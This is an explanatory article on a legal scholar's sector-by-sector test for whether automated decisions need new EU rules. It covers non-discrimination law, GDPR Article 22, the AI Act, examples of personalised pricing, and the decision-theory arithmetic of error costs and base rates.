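# Deciding sector by sector whether automated decisions need new legal rules

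## What is the three-question test, and where does it come from?

In automated decision-making, a computer system makes a decision about a person or a situation, or produces a score or advice that a human uses to decide. Police forces, banks, insurers, employers, benefit offices and hospitals use it, and all of them get some cases wrong. The harm a mistake causes depends heavily on where the system is used. If a police system wrongly predicts that someone is about to commit a burglary, officers may question and arrest an innocent person, whereas an advertising system that wrongly predicts the same person wants a lawnmower only shows them an advert they ignore.

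Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a legal scholar at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argued that differences of this kind are a reason to decide sector by sector whether automated decisions need new law. A sector here is a field of activity with its own rules, such as insurance or policing. Lawmakers would take one sector at a time and ask what its existing rules are for, what risks automated decisions pose there, and whether the law should change as a result. He did not name the method, so "three-question test" is only a convenient label. He first set it out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a report for the anti-discrimination department of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU. He restated it in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial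 intelligence* (2020), a journal article that grew out of the report.

### From a pattern in a group to a decision about one person

Some automated decisions involve no human, as when a spam filter moves a message to the junk folder. Others are partly automated. For example, a bank's system may score a customer's creditworthiness before an employee decides whether to lend. Zuiderveen Borgesius treats the two alike for most purposes, because the employee may add very little. People tend to believe computers or follow their advice, which psychologists call automation bias. An official may also rubber-stamp the output for lack of time or skill, or follow it to avoid blame for a bad decision. Some legal rules, however, depend on whether a human took part.

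Many of these systems use a predictive model. Developers give a computer a large set of past cases with known outcomes, such as e-mails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. The computer finds which characteristics correlate with each outcome. These correlations form the model, which an organisation then applies to new cases.

Individuals get hurt when a firm applies the model to a new case. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses a deliberately simple model in which 80% of the people in a certain postcode pay their bills late. A firm that relies on it refuses loans to everyone in the postcode, including the 20% who pay on time. If 1,000 residents apply, the firm turns away 800 late payers and 200 people who pay on time. The model has not malfunctioned, since it is right about the postcode, but it is wrong about those 200 people.

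Those 200 are false positives, meaning cases that the system wrongly flags as having the feature it looks for, which here is late payment. A false negative is a case that has the feature but that the system fails to flag. If the firm lends to all 1,000 applicants in a neighbouring postcode where only 5% pay late, it has 50 false negatives. False positives harm the reliable payers who are refused loans, while false negatives harm the firm, which is left with the bad loans.

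### Three general laws already in the background

In Europe, non-discrimination law, data protection law and now the AI Act already apply across many sectors, so whether a sector needs new rules always depends on what these laws leave uncovered.

Non-discrimination law bans both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or sex. Zuiderveen Borgesius's slides for a seminar on EU law, *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions* (2023), describe indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral practice that harms people of a certain ethnicity and is banned unless the organisation can justify it. (US lawyers call the nearest concept disparate impact.) A justification needs a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary for reaching it. Intent is irrelevant,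 so if the postcode in the lending example is home mostly to one ethnic group, the refusals may be unlawful even though nobody at the firm thought about ethnicity. The person who complains must first show the disproportionate effect, usually with statistics, but a rejected applicant on a bank's website cannot see whom else the bank rejected.

**Article 22** of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions as such. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the effects are serious, and most lawyers read that right as a prohibition. As Zuiderveen Borgesius breaks it down, four conditions must hold together:

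1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on the processing in question, with no real human part in it.
3. That processing is automated.
4. The decision has legal effects for the person, as with a ruling on a pension, or similarly significant ones, as when a bank refuses credit.

The prohibition does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or contract must let the person have a human look at the case, give their point of view, and contest the outcome. For example, a bank that refuses loans automatically through its website might let customers phone an employee who reconsiders the decision. The organisation must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

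Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it arguably does not apply if an employee refuses the loan after reading the system's recommendation. However, data protection authorities have said that a superficial human check is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22, and the EU's highest court has since read "decision" broadly in a case about credit scores. Data protection law as a whole is also limited to personal data. The statement that 80% of a postcode pays late identifies nobody, so the law does not cover the model itself, but it does apply when the firm uses the model on a particular applicant.

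Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, said the plan would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. National governments seem to have been reluctant to do this: *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights association EDRi, found that an early compromise text had apparently dropped the change to Article 22. The governments announced their common position on the package on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. The existing wording of Article 22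 stands until Parliament and the governments agree.

**The AI Act**, which the EU adopted in 2024, is newer than both texts that set out the test. It divides AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, including some kinds of social scoring and predicting that a person will commit a crime based purely on a profile or personality traits. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, whose makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and design the system so that humans can oversee it. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Most remaining systems face hardly any new obligations, while general-purpose models have their own chapter.

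A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices. Or it can appear on a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, which include welfare benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
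- the courts and democratic processes

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The start of the high-risk duties has been delayed. The list means that the EU's single law for all AI is itself partly organised by sector.

### The wording of the test

Both texts arrive at the test through the same argument. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that regulators should first enforce existing law better, then points to decisions that existing law does not cover. Most non-discrimination statutes protect a limited set of characteristics. An online shop might find that users of a certain web browser are willing to pay more, and charge them more. Browser choice is not a protected characteristic, so the statutes do not apply unless it is a proxy for one. A later paper,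 *Protected grounds and the system of non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Gerards, 2021), adds apartment numbers as another innocuous-looking feature from which a computer can build new categories of people. Such treatment can still seem unfair, for instance when poor people end up paying more. "Unfair differentiation" is a useful name for it, since "discrimination" suggests that the law already forbids it. Non-discrimination law also does little for the 200 reliable payers in the postcode example, whose only complaint is that the prediction was wrong about them.

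Since some unfair decisions escape the law, he concludes, governments should consider new rules. The test is his way of finding out where.

In the 2020 wording, the lawmaker first asks, "Which rules apply in this sector, and what are their rationales?" A rationale is the reason a rule exists. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions rules that protect a human right and rules that express a legal principle, such as equality, freedom of contract or the right to a fair trial. Rationales can also be economic. Insurance, unlike most other sectors, depends on risk pooling, in which many people pay premiums so that the few who suffer a loss can recover it. Sorting customers very finely by risk could undermine the pool.

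**What are the risks?** In 2018 Zuiderveen Borgesius asked "How is or could AI decision-making be used in this sector", and what the risks were. In 2020 he asked only "What are the risks of algorithmic decision-making in this sector?" His main example both times was criminal law. False positives are a serious problem there because they can lead to questioning, arrest or worse, and society should not accept automated decisions that breach the presumption of innocence or the right to a fair trial. The seemingly harmless case he compared this with changed from a pricing system that wrongly makes a consumer pay extra to a badly targeted advert.

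The older wording is better to work with. Listing the risks of automated decisions in a sector requires first finding out how organisations there use them, so the shorter question already covers the longer one. The words "or could" also make lawmakers look ahead, which matters because a statute takes years to pass and the technology changes in months. But they could also lead lawmakers to legislate against uses that never arrive.

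Counting the harm of a single error gives an incomplete answer to the question about risk, because small harms can add up when they fall mostly on one group. This weakens the advert example. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that the effect of a mistargeted advert is "often less harmful", and for a lawnmower advert that is plainly true. But his article also describes an experiment in which Datta and colleagues simulated internet users who declared themselves male or female. Google showed the simulated men adverts from a career coaching agency promising large salaries more often than it showed them to the simulated women. A woman who misses one such advert loses little, but if women in general miss them, the loss is considerable and none of them can see it happening. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly notes that paying 10% extra for a T-shirt may not matter much, but it could become a problem if certain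 groups structurally pay more.

**Should the law change?** After identifying the rationales and the risks, the lawmaker asks, "should the law be improved in the light of algorithmic decision-making?" To help answer this, the lawmaker asks whether automated decisions threaten the principles underlying the sector's law and whether they undermine its goals. If important risks remain unaddressed, lawmakers should consider amendments (in the 2018 version) or new rules (in the 2020 version). A gap in the law is a reason to discuss a new rule, but it does not settle what the rule should be or whether it would do more good than harm.

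### A trial run on online prices

Neither text fully applies all three questions to a single sector, but the 2018 report has enough material on online pricing for a rough attempt.

Freedom of contract is an important rationale in consumer sales. Shops may generally set their prices, and customers may go elsewhere. An online shop can recognise visitors through cookies, sort them into those who care about price and those who don't, and try to charge each the most they will pay. The US company Princeton Review charged between 6,600 and 8,400 dollars for the same online tutoring, depending on where the customer lived. Reporters at ProPublica found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to face the higher prices, whatever their income. Several online shops in the US also charged more in the countryside than in big cities, presumably because rural customers would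 have to drive for hours to reach a competitor. Rural Americans tend to be poorer, so poorer people paid more on average.

The law treats the two cases differently. The tutoring prices could be indirect discrimination under European rules unless the company can justify them, even though it probably never meant to treat Asian customers worse. The law already covers this kind of discrimination, but it is hard to detect because customers do not see each other's prices. The rural prices track income, and financial status is not usually a protected characteristic. Article 22 would seldom help either. The data protection authorities have suggested that price differences could count as a significant effect when prices are so high that they effectively bar someone from a product.

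Whether lawmakers should fill that gap depends on whether consumer sales law should address the fact that poor people pay more. A commitment to social equality gives a reason to think it should, but freedom of contract alone does not. The test narrows the dispute to this specific question, but someone still has to choose between the rationales to answer it.

### The argument for going sector by sector

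The case for the method rests partly on variety. A chess computer and a predictive policing system may use related techniques, yet the chess computer threatens nobody's rights. In most of its uses, Zuiderveen Borgesius argues, automated decision-making does not threaten human rights at all, so a rule for all of it would either burden harmless systems or be too weak for dangerous ones. (The second half of that sentence spells out what he leaves implicit.)

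He also holds that nobody can judge the fairness of an automated decision in the abstract. Even among systems that make decisions about people, the same argument carries different weight in different settings. The argument that someone was free to refuse has some force when a shop sets a price, but none when a court sets a sentence, where the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial govern instead. A general standard of fairness would have to be vague enough to cover both cases.

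The 2020 article compares automated decision-making to the industrial revolution, as a change of the same broad kind. Societies regulated the industrial revolution by passing separate laws on work safety, consumer protection, the environment and other matters as problems required them. They did not adopt a single statute to regulate it all, and could not have done so.

The comparison with industrialisation makes a good case that a single statute will not be enough. It makes a weaker case against having any general statute, because many of the laws that followed industrialisation were quite general. A work safety act, for example, can cover both factories and farms. The two instruments Zuiderveen Borgesius relies on most, non-discrimination law and data protection law, also apply across sectors. He grants that data protection law's broad approach has many advantages, mainly that lawmakers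 need not rewrite open norms for each new technology. But such norms are hard to apply, so in the 2018 report he suggests pairing broad statutes with regulators' guidelines, which are easier to amend. By then, European data protection authorities had issued more than 250 such guidelines since 1995. He wants to keep the general laws and enforce them, and thinks it "probably" not useful to add another set of rules for automated decisions as a whole, which is a milder position than the slogan "no general AI law" suggests.

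### What the test was made for

Zuiderveen Borgesius devised the test while writing about discrimination in Europe. Neither text covers privacy, freedom of expression or the differences between national laws, and the 2018 report explicitly excludes self-driving cars. Applying the questions to road safety or medical devices therefore extends them beyond their original scope. This seems defensible because nothing in their wording is specific to discrimination, but there are few examples to support it. Readers in the United States have to substitute different rules, and sometimes different rationales, before applying the test.

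The test takes up about one page of Zuiderveen Borgesius's 49-page report from 2018. He called that report a "quick scan", and in 2020 he offered his suggestions as "starting points for a discussion, rather than as definitive policy advice". He does not explain where one sector ends and the next begins, how to weigh many small harms against a few grave ones, or how large a risk must be before it counts as important. In the 2020 article, he follows the test with a list of questions for further research and public debate, including whether adjusting existing non-discrimination and data protection law would be enough without new rules, and whether there are decisions that algorithms should never take.

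## How do you find out what a sector's rules are for?

Many rules don't state their purpose. A speed limit sign shows only a number, and a statute may require a bank to check a borrower's income without explaining why. To answer the first question of the three-question test, the lawmaker has to work out these purposes, because the third question is whether automated decisions threaten them.

### Rights, principles and economic reasons

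Some rules exist to protect a human right, such as the right to a fair trial or to non-discrimination. Treaties and constitutions guarantee these rights, and a government that restricts one usually has to show that the restriction serves a legitimate goal and goes no further than necessary.

Other rules express a legal principle, meaning a general standard that lawyers apply in many situations. The presumption of innocence requires the state to prove guilt. Freedom of contract lets people choose whom they deal with and on what terms. Good administration requires officials to handle cases fairly and carefully, which normally includes hearing people before deciding against them and giving reasons. Rights and principles overlap, since equality and the right to a fair trial are both.

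Economic reasons for rules concern the problems that arise when people deal with each other without them. One side may know far more than the other, as a doctor does about a treatment. An activity may harm people who had no say in it, as when a speeding driver hits a pedestrian. A firm may have market power, so customers have to accept its terms because they cannot easily go elsewhere. Some activities, above all insurance, only work if many people pool their risks.

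It helps to know what kind of reason lies behind a rule, because different arguments count against each kind. New facts can defeat an economic reason. If patients could reliably judge surgeons, a licensing rule based on their inability to do so would lose its justification. But no statistic about how often suspects are guilty would defeat the presumption of innocence.

### Where to look

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), on equal treatment of women and men in the supply of goods and services, includes a recital affirming that everyone enjoys freedom of contract. Article 3 then preserves the free choice of a contractual partner, as long as that choice isn't based on sex. Recitals are a good source for the official reason behind a rule, but a poor one for the compromises that shaped it.

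Legislative records show more of the argument. In 2026 Maryland became the first US state to ban some personalised pricing outright, according to the National Law Review. Under the final bill, large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge someone a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2026). The department's *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) on the companion bill, as first introduced, shows that the ban covered consumer goods and services in general. Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* explains that legislators narrowed the law to avoid disrupting the sector.

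The record also includes reasons given by people who had no vote. In testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly (2026), the state's secretary for disabilities welcomed policies that promote "economic equity", but the majority did not necessarily vote for that reason. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists an association of advertisers and the technology group Chamber of Progress among the opponents.

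Judges sometimes spell out a purpose that a statute leaves implicit. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) recounts the leading American example, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had openly discriminated against Black workers until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. It then required a high school diploma and a certain IQ score for some jobs, although neither related directly to the work. Fewer Black applicants met these requirements, partly because segregated schools had given them a worse education. The Supreme Court held that the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. An employer that screens applicants with software today can run into the same problem if the software selects on traits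 that have little to do with the job.

If neither the text nor a judgment gives a reason, economic analysis of the sector can help. The analyst asks what would go wrong without the rule. Many countries make drivers buy liability insurance, for example, because a driver who seriously injures someone may be unable to pay. But a clever analyst can find a respectable reason for almost any rule, including one that an industry obtained for its own benefit, so it is worth checking the result against the record.

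The table gives a rough answer for seven sectors. Each sector's rules rest on several principles and economic reasons, and picking the main one is partly a matter of judgement.

| Sector | Main legal principle | Main economic reason | What an automated decision could upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Presumption of innocence | Harm to third parties: victims bear the cost of crime | Police may treat someone as a suspect because of statistics about other people |
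| Insurance | Freedom of contract, limited by equal treatment | Risk pooling | Very fine sorting may make cover unaffordable for people at high risk |
| Credit | Freedom of contract, limited by equal treatment | Unequal information: lenders cannot see who will repay, and borrowers may misjudge the terms | A lender may refuse reliable people without their learning why |
| Employment | Equal treatment | Market power: most applicants need the job more than the employer needs them | Screening may exclude a group for reasons unrelated to the work |
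| Welfare | Good administration | Risk pooling: taxpayers share risks, such as unemployment, that private insurers cover badly | An office may stop a payment without hearing the person or giving real reasons |
| Medicine | Informed consent and the priority of the patient's interests | Unequal information: patients cannot easily judge a treatment | A system designed to save money may put the budget before the patient |
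| Road traffic | Duty of care towards other road users | Harm to third parties | Rules that hold the driver responsible may fit badly when software drives |

### A shop's freedom to set its prices

Zuiderveen Borgesius tests non-discrimination law with a hypothetical online bookshop that varies its prices by location to increase its profits. People in streets where most residents are Roma end up paying 20% more on average. The example also shows how to work out a rule's purpose.

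By default, a shop may charge what it likes. Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that this includes freedom of contract, which implies that the parties may set the price.

The principle of freedom of contract has an economic justification. Competition normally protects customers, because they can leave a shop that overcharges them. This justification is weaker where customers have nowhere else to go, so it supports the higher online prices in rural America less well than the principle itself does.

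The limits on the shop's freedom also have purposes. EU law bans racial and ethnic discrimination in the sale of goods to the public. In *Chez/Nikolova* (2015), a Bulgarian case, an electricity company had installed its meters six metres up in mostly Roma districts and 1.70 metres up elsewhere, saying it wanted to prevent tampering. A woman who could not read her meter complained, and the Court held that the law protected her even though she was not Roma. The ban therefore protects anyone who suffers from the way a company treats an ethnic group, which presumably includes a non-Roma student living in one of the bookshop's expensive streets.

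The bookshop can still try to justify its prices, but it is unsettled whether higher profit is a legitimate aim. Making a profit is lawful, and the Court has accepted an employer's wish to appear neutral to customers as legitimate, relying on the same freedom to conduct a business. But the aims it has accepted tend to be more specific, such as preventing fraud, and it does not let governments justify discrimination by budget savings alone. If the shop's aim is accepted as legitimate, a judge has to weigh the shop's interests against its customers'. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that price differences are more problematic if they are large, if the seller has a monopoly, or if the product is a necessity such as staple food.

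Maryland's legislators similarly focused on necessities, limiting their pricing ban to untaxed food. Shops may still offer loyalty discounts and vary prices with delivery costs or local supply and demand. These exemptions show that the ban is aimed at using a person's own data to charge that person more, so ordinary differences between town and country prices would probably remain legal.

New York's legislators chose a milder rule. Retailers there must display a notice if an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data, according to Skadden's *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (2026). This addresses the real problem of unequal information. The Maryland note cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, that retailers can use mouse movements and the items left in an online basket to set individual prices. Shoppers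 don't see this happening. Greenberg Traurig says it was unclear how widely grocery shops had adopted such pricing. But a notice does little for someone who cannot afford the price. If lawmakers want to protect access to food, they need something closer to Maryland's rule.

### Conflicting, disputed and outdated purposes

Identifying the purposes of a sector's rules does not show which purpose should take priority. In the bookshop case, the shop can appeal to freedom of contract and its customers to equal treatment. Legal research can set out the arguments on each side, but Zuiderveen Borgesius concedes that weighing business needs against equality is largely a political question. People who trust markets more will be less inclined to limit the shop's freedom.

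Lawmakers can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. *Protection Against Discrimination in European Contract Law* distinguishes formal from substantive models of freedom. Roughly, a customer has formal freedom if nobody forces her to buy, and substantive freedom if she also has real options. Personalised food prices do not reduce formal freedom, but they may reduce substantive freedom for someone with only one shop nearby.

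Other purposes go out of date, and Petit and De Cooman's *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (2020) gives the example of compulsory insurance for drivers. Self-driving cars make it more plausible to hold the manufacturer liable for accidents, and a large manufacturer is much less likely than a driver to lack the money to pay. The original reason for making drivers insure themselves would then largely disappear. Insurers, however, have an incentive to lobby for extending the duty to self-driving cars, because they would have far less bargaining power with a handful of manufacturers than with millions of drivers.

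A more serious objection is that the first question favours the status quo. Lawmakers who start from existing rules tend to notice the interests those rules already protect. Petit and De Cooman argue that legal reasoning in general has this problem, because people write laws with a particular state of the world in mind, and reasoning from those laws creates blind spots when the world changes.

It can be a mistake to infer a law's purpose from the rules in force, because gaps in them may result from political deadlock rather than principle. EU directives ban shops from discriminating by sex and ethnic origin, but their bans on discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation apply only to employment. This gap is not good evidence that Europeans don't mind shops treating disabled customers worse. The European Commission proposed a wider directive in 2008, but it had still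 not become law when Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2020. Many member states had gone further in their own laws.

The best reply is that answering the question means stating the purpose openly, so people can challenge it. Once lawmakers state that drivers must have insurance because they may be unable to pay their victims, anyone can ask whether this reason still holds for a driverless car. Insurers who want to keep the duty then need a better argument than tradition. The second question also helps, because it covers risks whether or not an existing rule addresses them.

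This reply works well for outdated purposes, because lawmakers have a rule to question and facts to check, but less well for people whom no rule has ever protected. Nothing in the sector's law prompts lawmakers to think of these people, and lawmakers answer the third question by judging the risks in light of the existing purposes.

### Starting from the harm instead

Petit and De Cooman propose to begin with externalities, a term economists use for harms or benefits to third parties. They define it more broadly, as effects on anyone other than the AI system itself. An overcharged customer therefore counts, although most economists would treat her as a party to the deal. They match the legal response to the type of harm:

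- Discrete harms are personal, random, rare or bearable. For example, a gardening robot might mistake the neighbour's cat for a pest and spray it with poison. Courts can deal with such cases afterwards under existing law.
- Systemic harms affect a sizeable part of the population, or are predictable, frequent or lasting, as when machines replace workers throughout an industry. Here lawmakers should consider new rules, but estimate the costs and benefits first, try the rules out and measure the results. Japan, for instance, created special zones where robot makers could run tests on public roads.
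- Existential harms threaten humanity or the foundations of society. Lawmakers may act before any such harm occurs, because they might not get a second chance.

In the bookshop example, one customer who overpays for a novel suffers a discrete harm, while the harm is systemic if whole districts pay 20% more for years. The harm is also systemic if poorer rural customers consistently pay more, even though non-discrimination law was never meant to protect them. The model's main attraction is that it can identify harm to people whom the existing rules overlook.

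However, someone still has to decide what counts as a harm. Petit and De Cooman admit that this involves "a good deal of subjective judgment". When machines replace workers, prices may fall while unemployment rises. Personalised pricing is also ambiguous, because a shop may use it to offer discounts to people who would not otherwise buy. Judging it requires evidence about whether it hurts the poor more than the rich, as well as a moral view on whether the rich should pay more. Existing rights and principles are an imperfect record of how a society has answered such moral questions, but the externality model does not provide a better one.

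The model also sorts harms mainly by scale, which suits some sectors better than others. A rare wrongful arrest could count as discrete and be left for the courts to deal with afterwards. Yet the presumption of innocence protects each suspect from the start, however few mistakes the police make. Petit and De Cooman acknowledge a related difficulty with a self-driving car that seriously injures a bystander. The accident is personal, random and rare, but it may reveal a defect that worries everyone.

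For these reasons, the externality model seems more useful as a check on the first question than as a replacement for it. A lawmaker could first collect the sector's existing purposes, then list the people automated decisions harm and look for anyone those purposes leave out. In online retail, the poorer rural customers would be on that list.

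## How do you compare the costs of wrong decisions?

Listing the people harmed by automated decisions does not show how much each harm matters. A wrongful arrest is clearly worse than a badly targeted advert. It is harder to say whether refusing a reliable borrower is worse than lending to someone who defaults, or how many honest claimants a benefit office may trouble to catch one fraud.

To answer the second question of the test more systematically, the lawmaker first lists the ways organisations in the sector use automated decisions, or soon could. For each use, the lawmaker asks whom the decisions affect, what the two kinds of error look like, how often each occurs, what it costs, who bears the cost and whether the error can be undone. The table gives the answers for two uses.

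| | A bank decides on loans | A benefit office screens claims for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Applicants, the bank, and other borrowers if defaults push up interest rates | Claimants, their families and taxpayers |
| False positive | The bank refuses someone who would have repaid | The office treats an honest claimant as a suspect |
| False negative | The bank lends to someone who defaults | The office pays a fraudulent claim |
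| How often each occurs | Defaults appear in the accounts, but the bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid | Investigations sort out the flagged claims, but frauds among the rest stay hidden |
| Cost, and who bears it | Lost profit for the bank and a lost opportunity for the applicant; after a default, lost money for the bank and debt for the borrower | Stress or lost income for the claimant; after a missed fraud, lost money for taxpayers |
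| Can anyone undo it? | Often, if another lender judges the applicant differently | The office can repay the money, but it cannot reverse an eviction |

The row on frequency tends to be the hardest to fill in, even when the outcome seems like a plain fact, such as whether someone reoffended. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Counting returns to prison would overstate reoffending, because some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo had to turn a complex set of legal rules into a program to identify who had reoffended.

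### Choosing a cut-off

Many systems produce a probability, and the organisation using one has to decide how high the probability must be before it acts. For example, a lender's system might estimate the probability p that a loan applicant will default. C_FP is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid (a false positive), and C_FN is the cost of lending to someone who defaults (a false negative).

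If the bank refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lends, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. It is 50% when both errors are equally bad, rises as false positives get worse, and falls as false negatives get worse. The formula works for any choice between two options, as long as correct decisions cause no harm.

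Its best-known use is in criminal trials. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%.

Thresholds can also be very low. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule in general form and gives the example of a bank that approves card payments. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it 20 dollars, because the customer is annoyed, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars, because it may prevent more fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a 1,000-dollar payment once the probability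 of fraud passes about 4%. Of the payments it refuses at that threshold, roughly 25 are legitimate for each fraudulent one. For a 100-dollar payment, the threshold is about 15%.

Correct decisions also have a value in Elkan's example, and including it can change the threshold considerably. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes several proposals that all accept Blackstone's ratio but value correct verdicts differently. Their thresholds for conviction range from 55% to 95%. One proposal assigns +1 to a correct conviction, 0 to a correct acquittal, −1 to a wrongful acquittal and −10 to a wrongful conviction. A correct verdict is then worth 10 more than a wrong one for an innocent defendant and 2 more for a guilty one, so the threshold is 10 / (10 + 2), or 83%.

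DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that the ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted depends on the threshold of proof, how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent, and how many defendants are guilty. A 91% threshold therefore doesn't mean that courts will free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict. Suppose 1,000 defendants each have a 95% probability of guilt. A court with a 91% threshold convicts them all, including about 50 innocent people, and frees nobody who is guilty. A lawmaker therefore has to count the errors as well as look at the threshold.

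The predicted probabilities also have to be accurate. If 40% of the applicants whom a system gives a 20% chance of default go on to default, the bank will lend to people it meant to refuse. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) raises this problem of overconfident models and criticises the usual method for forcing a yes or no in every case. A system could instead leave uncertain cases to a human.

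### Whose costs count?

The formula works with any costs, and an organisation will normally use its own. In an invented example, a lender loses 1 in missed profit when it refuses a good borrower and 4 when a borrower defaults. Its threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), so it refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%. The imbalance is realistic. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes that a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns.

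Now suppose that a good borrower who is refused loses 5, perhaps because she cannot buy the car she needs for work. The cost of a false positive rises to 6, and the threshold rises to 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. The lender has good business reasons to refuse applicants whose chance of default is between 20% and 60%, but someone who counts both sides' losses would want them to get their loans.

That does not make 60% a sensible legal rule. The lender expects to lose 1.5 on a loan with a 50% default risk, so it would have to get a subsidy, charge other customers more or leave the market. Defaults can also hurt borrowers by leaving them with debts they cannot pay. If this harm adds another 5, the cost of a false negative rises to 9 and the threshold drops to 40%.

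It is easy to add up several people's losses without measuring them all from the same starting point. Elkan found this mistake in the cost table of a widely used German credit dataset. The table lists a cost to the bank of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing any customer leaves the bank's money unchanged, while a repaid loan earns it 1. The table therefore counts missed profits as losses but omits the profits the bank makes. The error happens not to change the threshold for approving a loan, but it makes the totals wrong, which matters to anyone comparing different groups of customers.

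People affected by wrong decisions often disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Jellema recounts a survey by Scurich and John about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient considered one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor considered one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. With these answers, the formula sets the probability of need required to justify restraint at more than 99% for the patients and 12.5% for the doctors.

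Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus on these costs to discover, and suggests adjusting the costs and the threshold until they fit together. The example is a fictional law that lets courts detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. Jellema first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10%. That seems far too low, and the ratio comes from a remark that compared three days' confinement with a killing. Jellema then makes a wrongful detention 70% as bad as a missed offender and arrives at about 50%. This method could be criticised for choosing the answer first, but anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to challenge.

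Another option is to try many ratios. If one policy does better across the whole range, nobody has to settle the exact ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) takes this approach to deciding whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal order or outside it. It evaluates policies at seven cost ratios, with thresholds from 91% down to 10%.

### When fraud is rare

Even a good system produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. The share of all cases that really have the feature is called the base rate. Suppose a benefit office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its screen catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. (These figures are also invented, and real benefit-fraud systems differ widely.)

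| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people flagged, only 900, or about 15%, have committed fraud. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them affects many people. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same screen would flag 13,500 people, and two thirds of them would be fraudsters. A system's test results on one group of claimants can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

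Overall accuracy doesn't help compare the costs of wrong decisions. The screen gets 95% of the claims right, but an office that flagged nobody would get 99% right.

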